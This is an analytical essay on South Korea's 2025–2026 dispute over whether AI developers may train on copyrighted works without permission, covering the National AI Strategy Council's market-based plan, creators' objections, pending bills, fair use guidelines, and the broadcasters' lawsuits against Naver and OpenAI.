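But an exception open to everyone would help Naver as well as start-ups, so Inno-Biz wanted small firms to come first. An industry official involved in research for the small-firm bill suggested limiting the exception to small businesses, or requiring that the results not be identical to the original data, according to the Asia Business Daily's *Government to Ease Data Regulations Hindering AI Training*. A size limit would need further rules to prevent a large company from buying a model trained by a small one, or buying the small company itself.

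High clearance costs mainly justify collective licensing. They justify an exception only for material that no organisation can license and whose owners a developer cannot find at a reasonable cost. They do not justify training without permission on the songs KOMCA manages or the news archives of KBS, MBC and SBS. Developers can easily identify those three broadcasters, though small developers may not be able to afford their price.

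Creators' groups respond that they are trying to make permission easier to get. At a meeting on 11 September 2025, they discussed licensing, pricing models and an integrated data centre, according to the Asia Business Daily's *Creators' Groups Call for Copyright Protection Principles in AI Training*. In November 2026 the Korean Publishers Association and AIWORKS, a company that tests AI systems, announced an agreement to build a supply of book data with the owners' consent, the news site KORIT reported. ZDNet Korea reported that month that the Culture Ministry was also preparing standard contracts for AI training.

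Much of this came too late for the firms that Park and Cho were speaking for in January 2026, because a start-up cannot use a data centre for training while it is only planned. Still, the reply shows that the problem can be solved while keeping the owner's consent, so the industry needs to explain why an exception would be better than creating the missing licences faster.

### What national competition would justify

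Both the industry and the Council made the third argument, which is about Korea's position in the world. A Council official told Korea JoongAng Daily in December 2025 that waiting for the market to negotiate "could take several more years". The official said that foreign models were already known to have trained on virtually all publicly available internet data, and that the Council had felt it must try everything it could.

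The comparison with foreign developers is a strong argument. If companies abroad have already used Korean web pages without permission, a strict rule applied only to domestic developers would weaken Korean models without paying Korean creators for that earlier use. The US government has since made a similar argument at home, supporting OpenAI in its dispute with the New York Times in September 2026 because restricting AI development through copyright could, in its view, harm American technology and competitiveness (Kim Dong-won, 2026, *미국 정부, AI 저작권 소송서 오픈AI 지지…"학습 제한하면 혁신 저해"*).

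Any government can make this argument, however, which weakens it. If each country relaxes its rules because another has done so, creators lose everywhere and no country gains a lasting lead. An exception is also a poor way to favour Korean companies, because foreign developers could presumably use it too. Choi Sung-jai, the Sejong University law professor, warned that overseas companies could profit from training on Korean content.

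The broadcasters also appeal to sovereignty, but to argue against training without permission. On 23 February 2026 KBS, MBC and SBS sued OpenAI in Seoul, the first time a Korean broadcaster had directly sought to hold a global AI company liable, according to the Asia Business Daily's *Terrestrial Big Three File First Copyright Suit Against OpenAI*. China Daily's *S. Korea's top broadcasters sue OpenAI* (2026) reported that their association called the case a matter of Korea's data sovereignty and wanted fair compensation from both domestic and global AI companies. Enforcing the same rule against both would remove the unequal treatment between them, but this depends on whether a Korean court will hold a foreign company responsible for training that may have taken place abroad.

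If a domestic AI industry benefits the whole country, taxes are the usual way to pay for it. A subsidy could go only to Korean developers, who could spend it on licences. A copyright exception without payment puts the cost on people who happen to own useful works.

The best answer to this is that negotiations can be slow, and money does not speed them up. A real emergency could justify letting developers start before the parties had agreed on a price, with a tribunal setting it later. But the speakers who invoked a "golden time" did not, in the newspaper's account, say when it would end or how much better Korean models would be with the extra data. In their letter to the Council, IMPF and the other signatories said that no country had produced evidence directly linking a TDM exception to successful AI systems. That is a fair challenge, although such a link would be hard to isolate even if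 it existed.

### Whether copyright risk has held back Korean models

Baek Eun-ok's claim that legal uncertainty was keeping developers from using data at all is too broad, because Naver, one of Korea's largest developers, trained its generative AI on news. Naver had officially acknowledged this by the time newspapers complained to the Fair Trade Commission, according to the Asia Business Daily's *Newspaper Association's First Sanction on 'AI News Learning'*. A lawmaker disclosed in October 2025 that news made up 13.1% of the data Naver had used for AI development, Korea JoongAng Daily reported.

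Naver later changed its practice. After the broadcasters sued in January 2025, it said it would listen to media companies about any future use of their articles, the Asia Business Daily reported. That October, Kim Gwanghyun, the head of its search and data platform division, told a parliamentary audit that Naver did not use data "without the consent of media outlets", according to the newspaper's *Naver* (2025).

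This is the best evidence that legal risk affects a Korean developer. Developers can argue that a lawsuit cut a leading Korean model off from recent news, while creators can argue that the law rightly made a large company ask permission first. Public criticism or Naver's other business with publishers may also have contributed to the change. Whether the change held back Naver's models depends on how much news Naver later licensed and how much worse the models were without the rest, and neither figure is public.

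The court has not yet ruled on whether the earlier training was lawful. *지상파 3사·네이버 ‘AI 무단학습’ 소송 내년 2월 선고* (이, 2026) reports that the parties finished their arguments on 1 December 2026 and that the judges plan to rule in February 2027.

There is less evidence about smaller firms, though the industry's case depends mostly on them. In The Asia Business Daily's account, none of the three industry speakers named an abandoned model or a lost investment. Inno-Biz reported that more than 67% of its member firms already used AI, but a firm can use a chatbot without training anything, so the figure is little evidence either way about copyright. Some gaps in the evidence are to be expected, because a start-up that never raised money leaves no model to examine.

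The letter's signatories went further and called the appeal to legal uncertainty "disingenuous". They cited a British parliamentary committee, which concluded that developers wanted a broad exception because weaker copyright would lower their litigation risk. That is plausible for a large company with its own lawyers, but less fair to a small firm, which can be sincerely unsure what the law allows and also prefer not to pay. A survey asking Korean start-ups which datasets they had dropped, and whether the reason was the law, the price or the lack of a seller, would be more useful to the Council than another warning about the golden time.

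## The Council's compromise and its passage into law

At the roundtable on 15 January 2026, two days after the joint statement, the Council told rights holders that it did not intend "use first, compensate later" to apply to works with a clear owner and an established market, The Asia Business Daily reported. The proposal Korea JoongAng Daily described in December was broader and also covered work by known owners who had not opted out. The Council had either narrowed its plan since then or explained it badly at first.

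### The scheme presented in January

Under the Council's scheme, a developer's duty to ask permission before using a work depends mainly on whether there is already a market for that kind of work. News, books, music and videos have known owners, and trust management organisations license them. The Council wanted developers to negotiate before using such works, and it wanted the government to encourage these deals.

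The Council proposed the opposite approach for works that have no market or no identifiable owner. The government would help owners refuse the use of their works, promote the use of works whose owners had not refused, and support the growth of a market. The Council's Baek Eun-ok cited online posts and works by unknown authors as examples. Baek also included works that no trust management organisation covers, and these may be a much larger group.

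This makes sense for a work whose owner cannot be found, because requiring permission would keep the developer from using it and bring the owner nothing. It is harder to see how allowing use without permission would lead to a market. A developer that may already train on a work has little reason to buy a licence for it, so a market could grow only if many owners first refused to allow training and then offered to sell licences.

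The Council also said fair use should cover AI training that serves the public interest and helps to expand the AI ecosystem. It gave the Science Ministry's independent AI foundation model project as an example. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to many tasks. Whether training qualified would depend on the model's purpose, regardless of the kind of work used to train it. The ecosystem condition is broad, since almost any successful AI company could claim to meet it. Courts decide what counts as fair use, so the Council would need legislation, or at least persuasive official guidance, to put the proposal into effect.

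Alongside the scheme, the government promised money for content companies. By the second quarter of 2026 it would draw up a plan that included an AI content fund, joint projects between AI companies and owners of intellectual property, and help with using AI in production. These measures could benefit a drama producer but probably not a novelist whose books are in a training dataset, so the fund is industrial support rather than compensation for training.

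### The adopted plan

The Council (국가인공지능전략위원회) adopted the final plan on 25 February 2026. The plan contains 99 tasks, one more than the draft, and 326 recommendations, according to MLex's *South Korea council adopts final action plan to foster AI-led transformation* (2026). It also serves as the government's AI Basic Plan for 2026 to 2028, which the Council issued with the Science Ministry.

The copyright item kept its number and runs to four pages, with an explanation of the problem followed by six recommendations. The Culture Ministry leads four of these and the Science Ministry two. The main differences from the draft are:

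| | December 2025 draft, as reported | Plan adopted in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright exception | "Explicit exceptions" for collecting and analysing web data (Salivio) | A closely similar sentence, in the explanatory part |
| Works open to "use first, compensate later" | Web data whose owners are hard to identify, and works whose known owners had not opted out (Korea JoongAng Daily) | Works that have no market and carry no refusal notice |
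| Copyright Act | Culture Ministry to prepare a revision by the second quarter of 2026 | Culture Ministry to produce a reform plan by the second quarter and a bill by the third |
| AI Basic Act or special AI law | Science Ministry to prepare a bill; reports differ on the date | Science Ministry to bring forward a bill by the fourth quarter, depending on progress with the Copyright Act |

A footnote to the plan's summary sets the clearest limit on "use first, compensate later". The government supports trade in works that have a market. For other works, it helps owners refuse use, and applies the principle only to works without a refusal notice. Task 32 does not use the phrase. It would allow developers to train on works that they can lawfully access and whose owners have not refused, with transparency about the training data and measures to encourage revenue-sharing later.

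However, the Council kept the sentence that had caused the most alarm, which said it was "ultimately" desirable for the Copyright Act to include an exception for collecting and analysing web data to develop and train AI models. The sentence does not exclude works with a market, such as newspaper articles and song lyrics, which are also web data. In April, six weeks after adoption, Salivio still reported the exception as the Council's proposal.

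The sentence could mean that the Council regards the market-based scheme as a first step towards a general exception, as the word "ultimately" suggests, or that it wants an exception that stays within the scheme's limits. The recommendations support the narrower reading, because they require the Culture Ministry to treat works with a market differently from works without one. Ministries have to act on the recommendations, so these should count for more than the explanation. Rights holders still have good reason to want the sentence removed, since a later government could cite it to support a wider law.

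The Culture Ministry's reform plan has to respect creators who want to give consent in advance and also let companies train on works "without legal uncertainty". The Council named two basic principles, protection of rights and fair compensation. For works without a market, it asked for a definition of permitted training, a no-training notice with an easy tool for applying it, and transparency. In its notes, it suggested requiring developers to keep their training data and outline its contents, and checking whether a generative model can reproduce the originals.

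The Council was much less definite about money. Its note on compensation calls for a change of attitude, with creators letting companies use their works to generate more revenue and then receiving a share of it. It mentions revenue-sharing, funds and vouchers as models to prepare for the long term. It makes fair compensation a principle of the reform but does not settle who would pay, how much or when.

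Both ministries must also secure "sufficient agreement" between AI companies and creators. The Korean word is *hapui* (agreement). Elsewhere in the plan, the Council used *hyeopui* (consultation) for ministries that only have to confer with each other. Taken literally, the condition would give creators something close to a veto. But the Council attached it to fixed deadlines and did not say who decides when agreement is sufficient. A ministry that had held several meetings and still faced opposition could claim to have met the condition.

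### Which objections the plan meets

The final plan is a large concession to the best-organised signatories. The songwriters in KOMCA, record producers and broadcasters had asked for prior permission, and the plan's general rule is negotiation before use. The plan also removes much of their fear that a legal rate would cap private deals, because no such rate would apply to works that have a market.

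The Council agreed with the groups' conclusion about these works but not with their reason for it. The Korea Newspaper Association argued that owners have a right to decide in advance, a right that would belong to a blogger as much as to a newspaper. The Council treated permission as a practical matter, something developers should ask for where feasible. People who see copyright mainly as a way to get creators paid can accept this position, but not those who see it as a right to refuse.

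The objection to opt-outs is now stronger for the creators still subject to them. The draft would have required both poets and broadcasters with their own engineers to opt out. The final plan exempts the broadcasters but still requires people outside organised markets to opt out, and they are often the least able to do so. The Council promised an easy opt-out tool, and a good one would help, but creators would still have to learn that it exists and use it in time.

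This could also divide the alliance. The Council's examples of fields with a market are news, books, newspapers, and broadcast music and video. They do not include painting or choreography, although painters' and choreographers' organisations signed the joint statement along with the broadcasters. The list is only illustrative, so a ministry could add them, but until it does, choreographers have more reason than broadcasters to keep opposing the plan.

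The groups gained a little time. The draft would have had the Culture Ministry prepare a revision by the end of June, while the adopted plan allows until the end of September for a bill. Three more months is not long for rewriting a contested part of copyright law. If the ministries take the requirement of agreement seriously, it could slow the process far more than the later deadline.

The complaint that the government was stretching fair use for private profit remains largely unanswered, because the state-backed models come from businesses, which the Council calls "national champion" AI companies. The Council argued that their models bring wide social benefits, and it also mentioned private models that aim to be open source. A model that anyone can download and adapt does give the public something in return, but this justification is weaker when a company gives away one model and sells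 access to a better one trained on the same works.

The Council and the creator groups are closer on foreign law than their language suggests. The Council observed that countries with a TDM exception tend to add machine-readable opt-outs and published summaries of training data, and it acknowledged that these exceptions had drawn criticism since the spread of generative AI. The groups had accused the government of hiding such changes. The Council still concluded that Korea needs a clear rule suited to its own circumstances, while the groups wanted Korea to keep requiring permission.

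### A song, a newspaper article, a forum post and a web novel

Even a song by KOMCA members, which looks like the simplest case, can involve several rights holders. Its writers are known, an organisation licenses it, and the Council named music as a field with a market, so a developer should have to negotiate. But a recording also involves the rights of performers and a record producer, so KOMCA may be able to license the words and melody but not the recording. The Council noted that unclear rights often prevent owners from selling works as AI data, or make them unwilling to.

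A song is harder to classify when a fan posts a cover of it online, because the words and melody have a market but the fan's recording probably does not. A sensible law would require permission for the song even if the fan had not refused training. Otherwise a developer could avoid asking KOMCA for permission by collecting amateur performances of its catalogue.

Defining the market by catalogue membership would also create a problem for songs outside the catalogue. KOMCA has been withholding registration from songs declared as made with AI, so a song with human lyrics and an AI-generated melody might be open to training unless its writer refused. A songwriter could then lose protection for the lyrics by honestly declaring how the melody was made. The Council cannot have intended this, and a rule covering all music would avoid it.

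A newspaper article is also on the Council's list. The publisher is easy to find, so an ordinary developer should negotiate with it. The developer should still negotiate if a reader copies the article into a forum, because the article still has a known owner and a market. But a crawler that collects the forum may have no information about where the text came from. Unless the developer uses software to recognise copied articles, the rule would protect little more than the newspaper's own website.

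A more serious problem is that the Council's provision for public-interest projects has no exclusion for works with a market. A company in the Science Ministry's foundation model project could therefore claim fair use of an article that its competitor has to pay for. The claim might fail, because the existing fair use test weighs harm to a work's market and the Council asked for a rule that follows the purpose of that test. But a law designed to remove uncertainty should specify which rule prevails. If public-interest status prevails, the developers of the largest Korean models could avoid the duty to negotiate.

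The scheme best suits an anonymous forum post, because the author is hard to contact and the post was never for sale. A developer with lawful access could train on it unless the author had refused. The scheme is weakest on refusal, because the website's operator controls the settings file that crawlers read. An operator might block crawlers even if the author has no objection, or admit them for a fee despite the author's objection. The Council spoke of the copyright owner's right to refuse but did not explain how an author could exercise it on somebody else's website.

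Payment is also difficult here because a developer cannot share revenue with someone nobody can identify. The developer could pay into a common fund, but the post's author would probably never receive any of the money. For most such posts, allowing free use would be more honest than promising compensation that nobody can deliver. Each author would lose little, although one who later came forward might reasonably disagree.

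The scheme fails for a web novel whose author sells episodes through a commercial platform under a known pen name but belongs to no collective organisation. Readers pay for the episodes, so a market exists, and a developer could contact the author through the platform. Yet Baek grouped works without a trust management organisation with works whose owners are unclear. Under that approach, a developer could train on the novel unless its author had refused.

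The wording of the adopted plan supports the opposite reading, though not decisively. It refers to fields in which a market has already formed, and book publishing is one of them. If belonging to such a field is enough, the novel is treated like other books even though its author has joined no organisation. If each work must be represented by an organisation, the novelist has to join one or post a refusal to keep the right that members get automatically.

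The compromise depends on what "market" means, and the Council used the word in more than one sense. It could mean a market in licences for AI training, but the Council wrote that this market is underdeveloped in Korea, so even much of KOMCA's catalogue might fall outside that definition. It could mean that a collective organisation exists, which fits the Council's examples but penalises independent authors. Or it could mean that people already buy and sell the work for ordinary purposes.

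Ordinary sale is the best of these tests. The case for letting developers proceed without permission is that they cannot find or bargain with the owner, but a developer that can buy an episode can usually find out whom to ask. The test would cover web novels, songs and articles but not forum posts. Getting permission for ten thousand web novels would still be expensive for a small developer, but that is a reason to make collective licences available to independent authors.

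### Reactions to the final plan

According to Park, the sixteen groups had demanded prior permission. The final plan moved towards this for works with a market, but the most visible reactions were still hostile. These came from overlapping alliances rather than from the sixteen groups acting together.

The music coalition launched the day after adoption, and its demand for a ban on training without consent is incompatible with treating silence as permission. The launch date is weak evidence that the coalition was reacting to the final text, because a coalition takes more than a day to form and its members had probably settled their demands before reading that text.

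The letter of May 2026 is better evidence, since its signatories had almost three months to study the plan. IMPF and the other eighteen organisations asked that no new exception be created. Film producers and record companies would have been among the main beneficiaries of a scheme that protected works with a market, but it did not win them over. They may have distrusted its vague boundaries, or expected a narrow exception to widen once Parliament had accepted the principle.

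### Bills and deadlines in 2026

The government was united at first. On 26 February, Culture Minister Choi Hwiyoung, Science Minister Bae Kyunghun and Lim Mun-yeong, then the Council's vice chair, agreed to work together on rule changes and support programmes, Asia Business Daily reported. They said they wanted the AI and cultural industries to grow together. The agreement mattered because Task 32 divided the legislation between two ministries responsible for different industries.

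By early December there was no sign that the Culture Ministry had produced the Copyright Act bill due by the end of September. Work on other changes to the Act continued. ZDNet Korea reported that the Korea Copyright Commission and two academic bodies had scheduled a 20 November conference on revising the Act. The advertised topics were a new right for performers against digital imitation and changes to the rules on transmitting works to the public. Neither change would settle whether developers need permission to train AI on copyrighted works.

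The ministry was also late with its standard contracts for AI training. They were due by the end of September, but ZDNet Korea reported that the ministry planned a public hearing on them for 26 November and official publication by the end of the year. The contracts were an easier task than the bill, because they need no vote in the National Assembly and owners who decline to use them lose nothing, so a delay to the bill is unsurprising. Given the May letter, it is also hard to see how the ministry could have claimed sufficient agreement by September.

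The Council's wording allowed either the government or a member of the National Assembly to introduce the bill. Unlike a government bill, a member's bill does not need cabinet approval, so a willing lawmaker could move faster than the ministry. However, that lawmaker would not be bound by the Council's instructions and could leave out the requirement to reach agreement with creators.

There is no sign that the earlier small-firm bill, which included the TDM exception backed by the Inno-Biz Association, became law. The lawmaker Kim Dong-ah's role is also uncertain. The May letter went to Kim's office as well as to the Council, so its signatories evidently expected Kim to have some influence over a copyright exception, but this does not establish that Kim sponsored the small-firm bill.

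The adopted plan offers small developers a different kind of help. The Council told the Culture Ministry to work with the Ministry of SMEs and Startups on its reform plan. It also asked the Science Ministry to propose vouchers that small AI companies could use to buy training data. The Science Ministry was to finish this plan for promoting trade in training data by the end of September 2026. Vouchers would address the complaint that small firms cannot afford licences, and taxpayers, not creators, would bear the cost. They would not help firms obtain works that nobody is selling.

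On 26 June, Lee Hoon-ki of the Democratic Party and nine other lawmakers introduced an amendment to the AI Basic Act. It would establish the principle that companies may use non-personal training data to develop and train AI, according to 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*. The sponsors wanted to cover areas that the Personal Information Protection Act does not directly govern.

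The bill poses no problem for data such as a factory's temperature readings, which identify nobody and generally have no copyright owner. But song lyrics, which can be copyrighted, are also non-personal data. A general permission in the AI Basic Act would not normally override rights under the Copyright Act, and the bill's stated purpose concerns privacy law. Still, a developer facing an infringement claim would have an obvious incentive to cite the permission. One sentence preserving the Copyright Act would remove this risk to creators without weakening the bill's stated purpose.

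Lee's bill was one of nine amendments to the AI Basic Act that lawmakers introduced between 22 June and 3 August. Most of the others concerned matters such as the security of AI agents, labels on AI-generated material and the use of AI in managing workers. 안 reported that two of the nine were still open for public notice on 7 August and the other seven were with the Assembly's science and broadcasting committee. The Science Ministry's own bill on public-interest models was not due until the end of December.

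### The legislative framework of November 2026

At its third plenary session on 6 November, the Council tried to bring order to this activity by approving a framework for AI legislation, which 김 (2026) describes in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*. Ha Jung-woo, who had taken over as standing vice chair, led the meeting. Lawmakers had proposed 477 bills mentioning AI in about 29 months, compared with 170 in the previous National Assembly's four years.

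The central principle is to amend the AI Basic Act or another existing law before writing a new one. Ministries should also prefer changing subordinate rules where that is enough. The Council made an exception for defence and national security, which the AI Basic Act does not cover. It also left room for separate laws in fields where speed matters to industrial competitiveness, such as AI data centres. *기본법 우선 등 'AI 입법 프레임워크' 나왔다…AI전략위, 7개 TF 신설* (박, 2026) gives the same four general directions: legislation centred on the AI Basic Act, closing the gap on defence, predictability for businesses, and quick action against harm.

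The November framework makes a special AI law on training data less likely. In February the Council had allowed the Science Ministry to choose between such a law and an amendment to the AI Basic Act. Under the framework, the ministry would have to explain why an amendment would not be enough, which would be difficult because the Council had already named an amendment as a suitable option. The same question would apply to the text and data mining (TDM) exception in a separate law for small firms, since the Copyright Act already sets out when people may copy without permission.

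Industry bodies could argue that the exception for industrial competitiveness applies because training data is as urgent as data centres. But drafting a separate law and fitting it to the Copyright Act could easily take longer than adding an article to an existing law.

The preference for amendments does not help creators directly, because a broad exception would affect a novelist in the same way whether Parliament put it in the Copyright Act or in a new AI law. The choice of law has more effect on who drafts the exception. The Culture Ministry is responsible for amendments to the Copyright Act, while the Science Ministry is responsible for the AI Basic Act and also runs the foundation model project that would benefit from the proposed fair use rule.

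Another part of the framework could work against creators, because the Council wanted ministries to clarify existing standards for companies rather than add obligations. Yet in February it had suggested requiring developers to keep and describe their training data, and creators' groups had been demanding disclosure since at least May 2025, both of which would be new obligations. The framework permits quick legislation when misuse of AI threatens life, physical safety or basic rights and existing law is inadequate, but a ministry might not consider undisclosed training data such a threat.

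The framework is also weaker than its title suggests, because it does not restrict what individual lawmakers can introduce, and they introduced all nine of the summer amendments. The Council plans to help ministries use the framework as a standard for reviewing bills and to monitor whether they follow it. A member of the Assembly could still propose a separate training-data law, with or without an exception for copyrighted works.

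At the same meeting the Council set up seven task forces. One has to work out how to secure more than a trillion tokens (the short pieces into which software divides text and other material) of training data. The target covers Korean-language and specialist data, data that combines text with images or sound, and data for physical AI. Another task force deals with AI in culture and content. The Council planned to settle the task forces' membership and timetables during November and start work at the end of the month. The Copyright Act bill was already two months past its deadline.

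## Whether existing Korean law leaves developers uncertain

The overdue Copyright Act bill is supposed to end legal uncertainty for AI developers, while IMPF and the other signatories of the May 2026 letter call the existing law adequate. Each side is right about some developers. Developers can be fairly confident that fair use protects a university that trains a model to study news coverage, but not a company that sells summaries of crawled articles. The law is hardest to predict for general-purpose chatbots, which fall between these two cases.

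The sides also disagree about which part of the law has to be clear. According to Asia IP's *South Korea issues guidance on copyright and AI training data* (2026), the Culture Ministry holds that AI training generally needs the owner's prior permission unless an exception such as fair use applies. Rights holders point to the general rule, which is clear, while developers point to the exception, whose limits are unclear.

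The lawyer Shin Yong-woo (2023) wrote in *생성형 AI 관련 저작권 쟁점과 대응 방안* that it was unclear whether Korean fair use covers training. A year later, CCIA, an industry lobby group, argued that current law can already permit such training. That position is in tension with the industry's case for a new exception, although it offers little reassurance to a start-up that might have to defend itself in court.

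### The fair use article

The fair use provision is Article 35-5 of the Copyright Act, which 염 quotes as last amended in August 2023. It covers situations outside the Act's specific exceptions. To decide whether a use meets the article's general test of normal exploitation and legitimate interests, a court has to consider:

1. the purpose and character of the use
2. the type of work and its purpose
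3. how large and how important the copied part is in relation to the whole work
4. the effect on the work's current or potential market or value

The article does not rank the factors, and courts may consider others. A court could find that three factors favour a developer and still rule against the developer because the damage to the market was severe.

Past rulings offer only limited guidance. Supporters of free training cite the Supreme Court's 2006 image-search decision, but it predates the fair use article by five years. In a more recent case, the public institute that sets Korea's university entrance exam had used literary works in its questions and then posted the papers online for anyone to download. The Korea Literary Arts Copyright Association, later one of the sixteen signatories, sued for damages. Despite its educational purpose, the institute lost its final appeal in July 2024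 (대법원, *2021다272001 손해배상(지)*, 2024). But it had shown the works themselves to the public, which a developer does not do merely by training on them.

### The Culture Ministry's guidelines

The government's earlier position sounded stricter. In October 2023 the Korea Copyright Commission presented a draft guide on generative AI and said, in connection with fair use, that a "separate contract is necessary". The Asia Business Daily's *The Significance of the Declaration* welcomed this as the government's first stance in the dispute between technology companies and the news media.

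On 2 December 2025, the ministry and the Commission announced new guidelines specifically about fair use and scheduled a session two days later to explain them, according to the Asia Business Daily's *Fair Use Standards for Training Generative AI on Copyrighted Works*. They published the finished version on 26 February 2026. The ministry released an English translation on 18 May and presented it at a World Intellectual Property Organization meeting, according to the Asia Business Daily's *English Version of "Guide to Fair Use for AI Training of Works"*.

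The guidelines explain the four factors and apply them to invented projects. These are most of the examples in the Asia Business Daily's *AI News-Summary Services That Swallow Entire Articles Deemed 'Illegal'*:

| Project | Likely fair use? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A news-summary service that crawls whole articles without permission | No | Readers no longer visit the publisher, which loses subscription and advertising income |
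| New textbooks from a company that trained on hundreds of textbooks it had bought | No | The new books could erode the educational publishing market |
| A paid voice-conversion service trained on thousands of purchased tracks | No | It harms the music market |
| A state-funded institute's language model for studying social inequality, trained on public data | Yes | The use is non-profit and creates new value without harming a market |
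| A model that summarises research, trained on open-access papers | Yes | It extracts ideas and data without imitating the papers' expression |
| A commercial crime-prevention tool that analyses movement in purchased films and dramas | Yes | It does not reproduce the films' expression |

The examples differ mainly in whether the finished product competes with the works used to train it. The textbook company's use is not lawful just because it paid for a copy, while the crime-prevention company's use can be lawful even though it makes a profit. The ministry also took a strict view of developers who bypass technical protections, including the settings files that websites use to exclude crawlers.

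The newspaper's description of the first group as "illegal" is too strong. The law firm Shin & Kim calls them cases in which fair use would be difficult to recognise, and notes that the examples are not even the ministry's official interpretation of the law. Courts can ignore the examples, so a developer that follows the guidelines can still lose, and a creator whose case resembles one in the first group still has to prove it.

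In January, the sixteen groups mentioned the criticism that the guidelines protect creators too little. That criticism concerned the December version, and reports of the groups' statement do not give its details. The groups would probably dislike several things in the published version. The Asia Business Daily's *Commercial Crawling Also Allowed If Criteria Are Met* reported that neither a commercial purpose nor automated crawling rules out fair use by itself. An organisation that believes permission must come first would object to any list of uses allowed without it.

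That objection is to Article 35-5 itself, which the ministry cannot repeal by issuing guidelines. As explanations of the article, the ministry's examples are quite favourable to creators, especially the one in which a company pays for every textbook and still probably infringes. A fairer complaint is that the ministry chose examples near the extremes. None of them closely resembles a general-purpose chatbot, which may answer questions about the news for one customer and write code for the next.

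### Two models trained on the same articles

Suppose a company crawls ten years of a broadcaster's online articles without a contract and uses them to train a chatbot that it sells by subscription. Suppose a university also copies the articles, to train a model that measures how coverage of housing policy has changed, and publishes only its findings. Both need permission or an exception to copy the articles, apart from any reports that merely convey facts, which copyright does not protect.

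The university has a strong case when it comes to the purpose of its use. According to Shin & Kim's account of the guidelines, a commercial use is harder to justify than a non-commercial one, and a use that shares the original's purpose is harder to justify than one that transforms it. The company's use is plainly commercial, but whether it shares the broadcaster's purpose depends on what subscribers do with the chatbot. If they ask about elections and scandals, the chatbot informs them much as the articles did. If they mostly have it draft e-mails, the company can argue that the articles only helped the chatbot learn Korean. Either developer would weaken its case by using pirated copies or evading a block on crawlers.

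The type of work helps both equally. Courts should be more lenient about the use of factual writing than of novels or music, and of published work than of unpublished work. The broadcaster's commentary would get somewhat more protection than its traffic reports.

Both developers copied every article in full, which normally counts against fair use. But under the guidelines, copying a whole work can be acceptable if the purpose requires it. The university can say that a partial archive would distort its measurements. The company has to explain why it needed this broadcaster's articles at all. CCIA's argument that a single item usually has little effect on a large model does not help the company, because it suggests that the company could have managed without the articles.

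Market harm is the hardest factor to judge. The university's findings do not replace anybody's news, but the chatbot may take readers from the broadcaster, and the ministry treated lost readers as decisive in its news-summary example. The guidelines also count lost opportunities to sell a licence as market harm. This reasoning is partly circular, because the broadcaster loses a licence fee only if the company needed a licence, which is the question before the court.

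Under the guidelines, a court can avoid the circular reasoning by asking whether an ordinary market exists or is reasonably likely to develop. Each licensing deal between a publisher and an AI company makes such a market easier to show. In its final plan, the Council listed news as a field with a market, and a broadcaster could quote that in court. So the company's fair use defence will probably weaken as licensing spreads, even if the statute stays the same.

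The university would very probably win. The company would probably lose if its chatbot substitutes for reading the news, but its chances would be about even if it designed the chatbot to avoid that.

A chatbot's output could decide a close case. 염 argues that a model's output will rarely be similar enough to any particular work to count as a copy of it. This is a notable concession, because 염's employer, an AI subsidiary of MBC, belongs to the group suing Naver. Shin Yong-woo wrote that if a model has more than a negligible chance of producing something close to its training material, courts should consider this when judging the training. Filtering out near-copies would therefore help the chatbot's developer, but the chatbot could still replace an article by retelling it in other words.

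If the university later gave its model to a company that used it to build a news service, a court would have to decide whether to judge the training by its original purpose or by the eventual product, because Article 35-5 does not specify which applies.

### The broadcasters' lawsuits

The signatories of the May letter advised the government to wait for "at least two significant court cases" but did not name them. The obvious candidates are the broadcasters' suits against Naver and OpenAI, both then before the Seoul Central District Court.

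*Broadcasters sue Naver for copyright violations* (Lee, 2025) reports that the suit against Naver, which began in January 2025, covers both HyperCLOVA and HyperCLOVA X. The broadcasters allege that Naver infringed copyright and broke the Unfair Competition Prevention Act. Naver cites its content-sharing contracts and fair use in its defense.

이 reported that at the ninth and last hearing, on 1 December 2026, the parties argued about unfair competition, damages, the scope of Naver's contract terms and whether copyright protects the news reports. The broadcasters put their loss at between 41 billion and 47.7 billion won (about US$30 million), based on the cost of producing their news and a 2025 study of how to price the use of news by AI. Their lawyer told the court that Korean law expects people to pay for using someone else's work and does not readily accept exceptions.

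The Korea Literary Arts Copyright Association also sent the judges an opinion supporting the broadcasters' aims. The association asked for a fair system of use and reasonable compensation, and said the case could affect all copyright holders.

The court will rule on 4 February 2027. According to 이, this will be Korea's first judgment on whether a large AI company could lawfully train on a news organisation's work. It may still disappoint anyone hoping for a general answer, because there are several ways to decide the case without giving one:

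- If the judges find that the contracts covered training, they have no need to consider fair use. Naver would win, and a start-up without such contracts would learn almost nothing.
- If they find that the contracts did not cover training, they will have to deal with fair use. But their answer could depend on facts peculiar to Naver, which runs a news portal as well as developing AI.
- If they accept the unfair competition claim, Naver could be liable even if it won on copyright. An exception in the Copyright Act would not automatically protect developers from claims of this kind, so the Council's reform could leave part of the legal risk in place.

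Naver seems unlikely to win by arguing that news has no copyright. In 2026 a court fined the operator of a YouTube channel for turning broadcasters' news footage into short videos without permission (Electronic Times, 2026, *“뉴스도 저작물” 쇼츠 무단 활용 벌금형*). Video footage involves creative choices that a two-line news item may not, so the ruling does not settle whether every article is protected by copyright. The case did not involve AI training, but it shows that copyright infringement can be a crime in Korea.

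The same broadcasters sued OpenAI three days before the ministry published its guidelines. They want damages and an injunction over the training of ChatGPT, China Daily reported. OpenAI relies on fair use, and the Asia Business Daily saw proof of concrete harm as the key issue. This case could produce a more useful ruling on fair use if OpenAI has no contracts with the broadcasters to use as a defense, but the judges may first have to decide whether Korean law applies to training done abroad. The court had evidently not ruled by December 2026, since the Naver ruling will be the first.

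### Waiting for the courts

The best argument for waiting is that judges can examine evidence that legislators lack, including what Naver copied, what its contracts allowed and how much the broadcasters lost. A legislature that acts first has to guess at these things, and its mistakes could be hard to reverse once companies have relied on the new law to train models.

But the February judgment will come from a court of first instance, and the losing side can appeal. As a rough guide, the appeal in the exam institute's case began in 2020, the Seoul High Court ruled in August 2021, and the Supreme Court finished the case almost three years later. If the Naver litigation moved at the same speed, it would end in about 2031, after developers had trained many more generations of models.

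While they wait, developers risk having to pay damages if they train without permission and falling behind if they hold back. Naver could afford to pay 47.7 billion won, but a typical start-up could not. Creators may never find out that a company used their work, and even if they do, few novelists could pay for a lawsuit that needs nine hearings before a first ruling. Waiting therefore suits large companies and large rights holders better than small ones.

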